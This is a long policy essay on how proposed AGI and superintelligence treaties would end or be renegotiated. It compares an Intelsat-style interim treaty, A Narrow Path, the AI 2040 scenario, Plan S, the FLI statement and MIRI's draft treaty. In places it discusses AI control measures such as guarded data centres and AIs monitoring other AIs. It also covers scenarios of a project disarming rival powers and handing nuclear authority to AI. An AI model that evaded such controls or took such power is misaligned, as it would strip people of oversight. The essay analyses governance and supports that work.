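### How Intelsat replaced its first treaty

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to set up a global satellite system with other countries. According to Forethought's history, the American government wanted a quick victory in the space race. It also wanted to head off a network that the telephone company AT&T was planning, which would have served mainly rich countries. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted temporary American control in return for a promise to renegotiate later, when everyone expected the American technical lead to be smaller.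 American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

Britain published the result in its Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Its annex gives the United States 61 per cent of the votes, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and Germany 6.1 per cent each. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. For some of these, another 8.5 points were enough if the committee had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but could not block them if those three countries sided with the United States.

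Countries that joined later could take at most 17 per cent in total, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than this:

61 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent

Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent, which must be a slip, because dilution could then have reduced it to 49.9 per cent, ending the US majority.

Like the AGI draft, the 1964 agreement has an event as its trigger and a fixed date as a backstop, but its founders decided much more about what would follow.

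| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat for AGI, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | One year after the first global system begins operating, or 1 January 1969 if sooner | No start date for talks |
| Who prepares the successor | The governing committee reports, reflecting all shades of opinion; the United States then calls a conference within three months | Not specified |
| What the successor must do | Keep the original aims, stay open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect members' investments, and give every party a say in general policy | Not specified |
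| Target date | 1 January 1970 | Five years after AGI, or 2045 if sooner |
| If members miss the target | The interim agreement stays in force until its successor does | Not specified |
| A member wants to leave | Three months' notice, and it pays what it owes | Not specified |

The committee reported in December 1968, before the satellites reached global coverage in 1969, so the fixed date rather than global coverage had started the process. Governments met in Washington in early 1969 and again in 1970, when Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The governments agreed on a text in May 1971, more than a year after the target date. The new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series), came into force on 12 February 1973, three years late. Satellite services continued throughout because the old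 agreement remained in force.

The delay suited the United States, which kept its majority for those three years. The new treaty needed approval from two thirds of the member states, together holding two thirds of the votes under the old one. The United States held more than half the votes, so it could have kept the interim terms in place indefinitely by refusing. According to Forethought, it was willing to move on because it had wanted the interim period to give it control of the first big choices, above all the type of satellite, and it had made those choices by 1971.

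### What the United States gave up

The 1971 treaty limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board, however much it used the system, and shared the excess equally among the others. A substantive decision needed either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share. With 40 per cent, the United States could still deny a proposal two thirds of the votes, but it needed three other governors to block the proposal entirely, whereas under the interim agreement it could block a decision alone.

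COMSAT stayed on as manager under a six-year contract, then lost the role. A new Assembly of Parties gave every state one vote. The single global system also became less of a monopoly. Members who wanted separate international satellites had to consult Intelsat first, but the Assembly could only make recommendations.

This "definitive" organisation lasted 28 years as an intergovernmental body. By the 1990s it faced competition from private satellite companies and fibre-optic cables. According to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), by the GAO, Congress's auditor, Intelsat's leaders had also come to think its decision-making was too slow. In November 2000 the Assembly, representing 144 governments, unanimously approved a plan to privatise Intelsat, as SpaceDaily reported at the time. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat moved its satellites and money to a company in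 Bermuda and gave the former investors shares in that company. A small intergovernmental body remained to look after countries that might otherwise lose service.

Congress had also sped up Intelsat's privatisation through the ORBIT Act of 2000, which made Intelsat's licences to operate in the United States depend on how it privatised. One member's domestic law therefore helped to shape the end of an international organisation. An AGI project could end in a similar way, because the draft allows members to transfer the project's intellectual property to private companies by a major decision. Satellite customers gained more choice from privatisation, but privatising a lawful monopoly on superintelligence could leave a few shareholders in control of it.

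### Where the comparison fails

Forethought accepts that AGI has far greater military and economic importance than communications satellites. It argues that the difference helps its case in one respect, because the United States depends on allies for chips and chip-making machines in a way it never did for satellites, so those allies could bargain for better terms. But that bargaining power might not last, because the United States could build its own supply chain or acquire enough chips to reach AGI.

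A bigger difference is that both sides of the 1964 bargain expected the American lead to shrink. The bargain worked because that expectation made a promise to renegotiate worth something to Europe, and the Americans expected to have to give ground eventually. Forethought notes that if AGI increases American dominance, the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence. Even if it promised in 2028 to renegotiate, other countries might be unable to hold it to that promise in 2036.

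Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario, which it calls speculative, that would make this worry much more serious. AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, and the first project to get there becomes, in effect, a world government. Such a project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. In that scenario, the interim board would control the world for up to five years before it had to agree on a permanent constitution, and Europe's leverage in 1969 would be a poor guide to anyone's leverage then.

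The same scenario is Forethought's main reason for wanting an interim treaty. Designing a government for a world with superintelligence is very hard, and people will do it better after more thought and with AI to help, so it would be reckless to fix the terms permanently in the 2020s. For example, Forethought wants fixed voting weights in case a country multiplies its population after AGI, perhaps with digital citizens, to win more votes. But it accepts that fixed weights could become badly unfair as populations change, and a scheduled renegotiation would let members correct them.

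This is a good argument for provisional terms, but a weaker one for starting the clock at AGI and then allowing five years. The negotiators would be relying on AI whose values the interim board had approved, and those in the strongest position would benefit from delay. Members could start drafting the successor earlier, when the project reached a less advanced capability such as automating most AI research, and keep the five-year limit as a backstop. Another note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) makes a similar proposal. When AI crossed defined thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties.

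### The author's doubts

The Intelsat plan tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, despite the worry about concentrated power. Sharing control among democracies should make a dictatorship less likely than under a purely American project, since each government would fear losing out to the others. However, a single project puts more power in one place than well-regulated private companies would. The plan also concedes that its founding group leaves most of the world's people with little say, but defends this as perhaps the best arrangement the United States would accept.

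In a footnote, the author reports becoming "more hesitant" about the idea since first writing the plan, for two reasons. The author now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The author also thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will speed up progress only modestly. If progress is that gradual, a five-year interim period looks much safer, because no one would gain an overwhelming advantage before the talks finished. But there would also be less need to give one project a monopoly.

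## Pauses that run to a date or through phases

The deadline in Forethought's Intelsat plan applies to negotiators, who would settle permanent terms while the project kept building AI. Two other plans use dates and phases to hold back the technology itself. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, would keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 subtitled "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Neither plan would lift its restrictions automatically when that time is up.

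### Twenty years as a minimum

Miotti and his co-authors start from the premise that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people. They ask what would solve that problem for "at least 20 years", and propose three phases.

In Phase 0, called Safety, countries would act immediately, largely through their own laws. They would ban superintelligence, AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the systems they run on, and AIs whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. They would also license large training runs. If governments implement these measures properly, the authors expect them to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.

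Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep the bans from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue developer. A treaty would create a joint laboratory called GUARD, a tribunal for disputes, and an International AI Safety Commission to set and enforce limits on computing. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers develop the science needed to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) that stays under human control.

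A Narrow Path treats 20 years as both the minimum length of the pause and a target for Phase 0. A set of bans that would probably fail in year 12 would be too weak by the plan's own standard. Nothing becomes legal in year 21 just because the time has passed. Even completing all three phases would not clearly make it permissible to build superintelligence, because Phase 2 aims only at controllable AI. For diplomats, though, the 20 years would work as a deadline for finishing Phase 1. If Phase 1 took 25 years, the last five would rest on national bans that nobody had designed to last that long.

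Phase 2 can begin only once governments have prevented rogue superintelligence and a stable international system is in place. An outsider could check compliance with some of the rules, for example by comparing a training run with its licence, but would find it hard to check either condition. The only evidence of prevention is the absence of a disaster. Stability can be judged mostly in hindsight. The League of Nations, for example, looked healthy enough when Germany joined in 1926, years before it failed.

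To judge whether Phase 2 should start, an outsider would need a way to measure how capable an AI system is and predict what it will do. *A Narrow Path* calls for a "science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement), but places it in Phase 2, too late to inform that decision. The Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* discusses the current lack of such a science, including how badly people can predict the abilities of future systems.

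### The deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* is a year-by-year story with long supplements, written by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. The six writers describe the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Kokotajlo acknowledged on a Lawfare podcast that the scenario assumes the government does what he and his co-authors recommend.

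The year 2040 is therefore the date of an event in a story, and no government in the story signs a clause that ends anything in 2040. Larsen described the aim to Axios more loosely, as spreading development over a decade or so. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, gives about ten years for the stage that the scenario fits between 2035 and 2040, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The main steps are these:

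| Time in the scenario | What happens | What has to be true first |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States makes a deal with China | An election fought largely over AI has produced a president willing to slow down |
| 2030, for about a year | Nobody trains new models | Equipment for checking on each other is in place |
| Early 2030s | Companies train models again, under a shared ceiling | Governments have agreed on rules, and companies publish their algorithms |
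| About 2035 | Progress stops near the level of top human experts | Models have reached that level |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI, and superintelligence soon follows | Very high confidence in alignment |

The conditions in the right-hand column matter more than the dates. If models reached the level of top experts in 2033, the second pause would presumably start that year.

Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the scenario, recommended removing the dates because readers would focus on 2040 and ignore the details. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, disagreed because he thought critics would have mocked a plan without dates. Mowshowitz also relayed a suggestion from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that believers and sceptics agree now on which alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, would make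 both sides take a slowdown seriously. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have already gone past many things they used to call red lines.

The deal depends on chips. The two governments jointly control the supply of new ones, trace the existing ones (the authors think the governments could find 98.5 per cent) and move them into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train and sell models. They have to publish their algorithms but not their model weights, which the authors want to keep from secret projects and terrorists. Other countries join as something like observers and get a share of the benefits.

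### What would justify going on

During the early 2030s the two countries raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, which implies that either can block a rise by refusing. The argument for each rise depends mainly on control, meaning that the AIs could do little harm even if they wanted to. They would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them, and people would investigate anything suspicious. Alexander thinks that with enough care these measures could contain AIs at the level of top human experts, but not a superintelligence. This is the main reason the scenario stops where it does.

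Going further requires alignment, for which Lifland sets the bar at "very high confidence". Huge numbers of expert-level AIs would spend the second pause on alignment research, and in the best case they would replace today's models with a kind of AI that people can prove things about. Governments would then give the aligned AIs final authority over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders kept control of ordinary policy. If a leader attempting a coup ordered a launch, the AI would refuse.

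This is a handover to an AI. The American and Chinese governments no longer need to trust each other to keep the deal, because AIs that both consider trustworthy would hold the powers that could wreck it. Alexander adds that if the AIs then said it would take until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should wait. The scenario has an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) soon after the 2040 handover for the sake of the story.

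How capable AI must be before humans hand over to it is less clear than the timetable suggests. The scenario's alignment roadmap calls the least capable AI that humans could hand over to "Min-H", and says it must at least be able to automate AI research and continuing technical safety work. A reader who wrote *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* found the explanation of why this is a natural stopping point "pretty fuzzy". In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author agreed that it may be very hard to make AIs wise enough about philosophical questions to make these decisions, and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The co-author also noted that the roadmap assumes a plan with much less time to spare.

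### Who would decide

In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Such models would be worth a lot of money, but safety checks at the time depend on studying a model before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, a practice is banned everywhere if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

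The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes this passage to argue that the plan is only half a deal. The plan explains in great detail how each government would monitor the other and how each could destroy the other's computers, but says almost nothing about how they would settle disagreements short of that. Agreements normally narrow the room for bargaining, and leaders would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing the rules. The essay also suggests that the gap may be deliberate, because a procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. With only two parties there is no tiebreaker, and neither would want a third country to act as one.

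Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better one. He argued that even a "relatively structureless" deal, in which nations see each other's research and muddle through case by case, is a significant improvement on the present. That's a fair defence of the deal as a way to prevent a race, but it works less well for the decision to end the second pause. Nations muddling through can correct a bad ban on one training method, but they might not be able to correct a mistaken decision to build superintelligence.

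The United States may also be harder to bind than the scenario assumes. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan has a president commit the country to a decade-long regime as if one person ran it. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear the constitutional claims. The scenario openly assumes wise American decisions, so the objection points to a limit on what it can show more than a flaw in its logic. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036, and any later government could decide that the pause had gone on long enough.

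### If alignment stays unsolved

Kokotajlo answered this in an 80,000 Hours interview. In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary, he says the pause may then continue indefinitely and doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time. The scenario's happy ending requires them to succeed.

An indefinite pause would leave the parties with the open-ended ban they were trying to avoid, and the AIs and data centres it covered would be far more powerful than those of 2030. According to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, output roughly doubles every year in the scenario, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would have to keep refusing further AI advances to people who had grown rich from earlier ones.

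In the comments that Mowshowitz collected, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and continue. But he thinks the attempt might also produce evidence that convinces world leaders to stop completely. For him, the best thing about the second pause is that it could become permanent enough to save people from the third stage.

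### Why plan an end at all

The AI Futures Project considers superintelligence dangerous, yet its plan ends by building it. Its main reason is that treaties decay. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's example of the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which "fell apart after thirty years". If an AI deal went the same way, the race would begin again, and the project would rather build superintelligence sooner under good conditions than later in a chaotic scramble. Alexander adds the example of the nuclear deal with Iran, which broke down much sooner.

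The START example cuts both ways, because thirty years is three times as long as Plan A needs and ten years longer than the bar in *A Narrow Path*. Lifland's estimate is much gloomier. He puts the risk that a deal to slow or pause AI will dissolve or become badly impaired at roughly 35–40 per cent within five years, with large error bars, and he thinks the two outcomes contribute about equally. If the risk stayed the same in each later period of five years, which is a crude assumption, the chance of an intact deal would fall like this:

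- after 5 years: 60–65 per cent
- after 10 years: 0.60² to 0.65², or about 36–42 per cent
- after 20 years: 0.60⁴ to 0.65⁴, or about 13–18 per cent

On these figures, a twenty-year pause would probably fail, which is a serious objection to *A Narrow Path*. Miotti's group can reply that Phase 1 is meant to make the deal sturdier, and that a treaty may well become harder to break once it has survived its first years. But Plan A would also have a less than even chance of reaching 2040 in good order. It looks better only because it would get more done before a collapse. Lifland argues that if the deal dissolved after three years, Plan A would already have used improved AIs for a lot of alignment research and for better government decisions, while a full stop would have delayed AI for the same time without that work being done.

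The authors have other reasons not to wait too long, which together suggest a wait of decades at most. They assume that each side hides the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors can't find and uses them for the most dangerous project it can manage. They calculate that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a project that now needs a data centre the size of a city might eventually fit in a university laboratory, and inspectors could no longer find every dangerous project. Alexander also argues that waiting longer increases the risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI might have helped to prevent.

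One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted the calculation about hidden projects, asking why a secret programme would need until the 2040s to finish what an open race would have finished in about a year. The project answers that a secret programme would have a tiny fraction of the computing power. It also thinks a sudden breakthrough is unlikely, because discoveries that work with much less computing power than the leading models use have been rare.

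### Plan S, the full stop

Of the alternatives the scenario sketches, its authors are most sympathetic to Plan S, short for "shut it all down". The simplest version stops AI development everywhere and permanently. They prefer a version in which the world stops making frontier AI more capable, spends several years planning a safe path, and then resumes. Lifland describes the halt as lasting at least three to five years, followed by much slower progress than in Plan A. Even if the risk of collapse were very low, he would want the world to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years. His three to five years is a minimum, like the twenty years in *A Narrow Path*, so it does not set a date for restarting.

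The authors would choose Plan S if the deal is stable, and if building more capable AIs early in the deal adds little to safety or creates more risk than it removes. They would choose Plan A if the deal is unstable and the extra capability is both useful and safe. They think a good version of Plan A would probably avoid a loss of control, and that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. Kokotajlo called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

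The two sides disagree about how long a deal would last and how useful expert-level AIs would be for alignment research. Supporters of a full stop doubt that current kinds of AI are good at the most important research. They also argue that a rule like "don't train new models" is easier to adopt and keep than one that requires regulators to judge, month after month, which models are safe enough. A deal that had already gone past the obvious stopping point might be weaker, because the parties would have no obvious limit to hold to. Lifland guesses that it would be stronger, because better AIs would help invent technology that stabilises the deal, though he is not confident.

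Another commenter on the announcement suggested making a stop last by dismantling the industry that makes advanced chips, including the chipmaking machines and the teams that know how to build them. Kokotajlo thought this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that by 2040 countries might still be negotiating a safe restart while a covert project with 100,000 chips had improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and might be a few years from automating AI research. A few hidden chips that matter little while everyone else has millions could be decisive once everyone else has given theirs up.

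Some supporters of a long pause would use the extra time to raise human intelligence, because they think much smarter people would handle superintelligence better. Kokotajlo replied that greatly raising the whole world's intelligence would be very unlikely even in 60 years, and that a small group of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

### If the deal breaks

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the computers are supposed to be destroyed if the deal dissolves. China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, so that each country's machines are within easy reach of its rival. If the deal collapsed, American forces would move on the Canadian sites, and China would destroy its machines before losing them. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. The AI Futures Project calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", after the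 nuclear doctrine.

Tom Davidson doubts that anyone would carry it out. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the deal halts software progress but lets computing grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A collapse would therefore set off an explosion faster by these factors:

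- 2033: 5² = 25 times, so a year's progress takes about two weeks
- 2040: 5⁴ = 625 times, so a year's progress takes about 14 hours

A cheat could also immediately start using the published algorithms that the parties had banned as too dangerous. Davidson compares all this to building a fire research station out of dry wood.

Punishing a country that broke the deal would be hard. If the United States secretly broke it, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would also have to destroy the robot factories that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would then lose its own data centres. Both countries would have to rely on stored chips, and China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. The United States might also have copied its new models elsewhere before the attack. Fear of retaliation deters a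 nuclear first strike, but here it would deter China from punishing the violation, and China would be tempted to join the race instead.

The critic of the missing decision rules also notes that radar can detect a missile launch in nuclear deterrence, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the judgement of a panel of experts who disagree. Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. That might make the threat credible, but it would also let AI systems end the treaty, possibly years before anyone had shown that they were aligned.

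Larsen accepts much of the danger. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, he argues that building the extra data centres is a good idea only if fast progress brings large benefits, inspectors can reliably check what the computers are doing, and the threat of destruction is reliable.

Davidson would reverse the order, holding the amount of computing fixed and letting software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than data centres do, and that smaller models may reason in ways that people cannot read. But the parties could switch later by adding computers. If they added computers first and then found that inspection did not work, they would have to persuade governments and investors to demolish extremely valuable data centres.

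## Pauses that last until conditions are met

The AI Futures Project gave its pauses a target year. Campaigners for a longer halt mostly refuse to name one, because nobody knows how long the research will take. They make the end depend on what people have learned. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. More than 800 scientists, executives and public figures had signed it by its release on 22 October 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025).

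### Two conditions and no judge

The one-sentence demand is to prohibit the development of superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute doesn't name anyone to judge whether these conditions are met, or say how to measure them.

The ban is "not lifted before" the two conditions hold, which leaves governments free to keep it afterwards. Scientists must also agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be. Almost all researchers might accept that a patient laboratory could build it safely, while many still doubted that the leading laboratory would be patient with a rival close behind. In that case, the required consensus would not exist.

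Public support might be easier to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the organisers' polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the demand and 5 per cent supported the status quo. A government could repeat the poll every year to see whether most people still agreed. But the institute does not propose this, and it does not specify whether the support must come from the American public, the Chinese public or the whole world.

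This second condition also has little to do with safety. If researchers solved alignment completely but most people still did not want machines cleverer than themselves, the ban would continue. That position is coherent, but it means the Statement could justify a permanent ban as easily as a ten-year one.

It would be unfair to judge a petition by the standard of a treaty. The institute says it aims to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush, and loose wording helps because people who never want superintelligence can sign alongside people who want it in fifteen years. The institute gives two different signature totals, 71,390 on the Statement's own site and 134,015 on the institute's list of open letters.

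### The conditions in the MIRI paper

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper quotes the Statement and describes what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

The agreement would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much to train its V3 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. Anyone with more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared and inspected facility. Governments would ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. As a last resort, members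 could use sabotage or military force against anyone who tried to build superintelligence anyway.

Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They write that the conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include":

- a strong field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving its problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
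- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored project that develops AI "with due caution".

World leaders might also want progress on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability, they add, and the details are open to debate.

It is unclear whether a government would have to see all four conditions met or only some, and this matters a lot for how long the halt would last. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of being met within twenty years, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent. The conditions are probably somewhat correlated, which would make the combined chance higher, but every extra problem that leaders add to the list makes it lower.

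The first condition is also in tension with the paper's own argument. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Even a perfect record on the weaker models that the ban allows would therefore be only partial evidence.

The fourth condition is slightly circular. The global project would have to exist before the ban lifted, but until then it could not train anything large without a special exemption. Finke thinks creating such a project might take unprecedented cooperation between states. He also points out that if a particular state had to be part of the project, that state would have considerable influence over whether the agreement continued.

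In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to superintelligence in six stages. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that prevent superintelligence from being built safely, and in the sixth it applies the solutions. Scher and colleagues give no test for moving from the fifth stage to the sixth.

### A treaty of unlimited duration

None of the four conditions appears in the draft treaty that accompanies the paper. Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration". Article I commits members not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and makes no exception for a safe one. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so the treaty would ban even an obedient system with that ability.

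The only hint that the ban might end is in the preamble, which affirms the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions". A lawyer could cite those words to argue that the parties always meant the ban to be temporary, but the phrase would not authorise anyone to lift it.

Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because it also has unlimited duration. But the convention was meant to be permanent, so unlike a ban that is meant to end, it did not need a way to decide when the conditions for lifting it had been met.

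All the parties to the draft treaty meet three years after it takes effect, and every three years after that, to review whether it is achieving its purposes. Members could use these meetings to discuss whether the conditions for lifting the ban have been met, but judging this is not part of the conference's mandate, and the conference could not change the treaty if it decided that they had. The draft is an illustration, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to negotiate their own version, so a real treaty might well fill this gap.

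### How the limits could loosen

The agreement has no end clause, so its limits could loosen only through provisions that exist for other reasons. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement and acts only by consensus. The Director-General of the technical body under the Council can propose a higher training cap, but either government can veto it.

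The Director-General can also change the cap immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. This power looks designed for lowering the cap after an alarming discovery, but a Director-General who feared a secret project outside the treaty might try to use it to raise the cap.

Exemptions would be easier to obtain. The technical body may exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even when they need more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An exemption needs no vote and stands unless a Council member vetoes it, and the draft sets no limit on its size. Over ten years the technical body could reopen much of the field in this way without the treaty ending, though Article I would still forbid superintelligence.

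The United States and China, the two governments on the Council, could amend Article I by agreeing between themselves. They must send proposed amendments to all the other parties with an explanation, but the amendments take effect once the Council agrees. Other states can send suggestions, which the Council may ignore. The article doesn't require the "substantial support from the parties" that the commentary describes. The two governments could therefore legalise superintelligence without a vote by the other parties, even after a hundred states had handed their chips over to inspectors.

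*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a sister draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It has the same caps and unlimited duration, but it would spread control more widely by setting up an International Superintelligence Agency with a larger council.

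| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China, which can add members | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten with elected two-year terms |
| Raising the training cap | Both governments must accept it | A majority of the members present and voting |
| Exempting a larger training run | The Director-General must consider it safe, and either government can veto it | The Director-General must consider it safe, and two thirds of the Council must approve |
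| Amending the treaty | The Council alone | Every party must accept |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, and the state gives up its large chip clusters | The same |

No country has a veto in the book's Council. Its quorum is ten members, so if only ten attended, six votes could raise the cap, even if the United States and China both objected. Amending the treaty is far harder. A third of the parties must agree to consider a change, and any single party can then block it, even if the Council recommends it. When the Council does recommend a change, a party that stays silent for ninety days counts as accepting it.

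In the book's version, members could legalise enormous training runs fairly easily but could hardly ever legalise superintelligence. Under both drafts, anyone who trains above the cap without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. If the Council raised the cap a thousandfold, that presumption would no longer cover a developer who trained just below the new limit, so inspectors would have to prove what the developer intended.

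### Leaving the treaty but not the ban

Both drafts let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, a standard formula in arms control. They also include a non-standard requirement that, during the twelve months' notice, the departing state must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After it has left, it cannot buy replacements from members, which may still attack its facilities if they find credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

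A state that obeyed these rules would be worse off outside the treaty than inside it. The drafters want this because they fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow.

The United States seems unlikely to ship its biggest data centres abroad because a treaty it was leaving required it to. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. They suggest stronger measures that the parties could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

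If the United States withdrew before the paper's two-member Council had added anyone, China would be the only member left. It could then reach consensus alone and amend the treaty for all the remaining parties.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt may not last as long as it should. A country outside the agreement might catch up, or a member might run a secret project. World leaders could then weigh the risk that someone else builds superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. The drafts have no procedure for that decision, though it may be the most likely way for such a treaty to end.

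### A precise end for the use of force

Both drafts are much more exact about when an attack must stop. They allow "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres, when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The attacking state must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It must then stop "without delay" if any one of these things happens:

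- the coalition, or in the book's version the agency, certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased;
- inspectors verify that the target has surrendered or destroyed the chips or other assets concerned;
- the attacking state itself decides that the threat has abated.

This passage has almost everything the ban lacks, including triggers, evidence and a decision-maker. The Council also reviews each action afterwards and can punish a state whose attack was unnecessary or disproportionate. The passage and the ban probably differ because inspectors can count destroyed chips, but nobody can measure how much scientists understand about a machine that does not exist yet.

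The paper lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions, while the book's version has no such veto. If the United States were bombing a data centre under the paper's rules, it could presumably veto the certificate that would oblige it to stop.

### Two proposals that foresee an end

Andrea Miotti, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, drafted a treaty with Akash Wasil two years before the MIRI paper, and it does include a condition for lifting its cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) would prohibit AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>. Under Article VI, an international agency may lift the cap if it "acquires compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

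The treaty gives an agency the power to lift the cap, but that agency would not exist when the treaty takes effect. The parties only promise to negotiate in good faith to create it, and if the talks failed, nobody would have the power to lift the cap. The agency would also research how to control powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work. Article II bans human-level AI and superintelligence separately from the cap, so on a literal reading, building superintelligence would still be illegal even if the agency found it could do so safely and lifted the cap.

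The parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the cap. Miotti expects them to lower it as algorithms improve. The treaty has no expiry date and no amendment rule. A state can withdraw on six months' notice without giving up its chips, which makes the treaty much easier to leave than either of the 2025 drafts.

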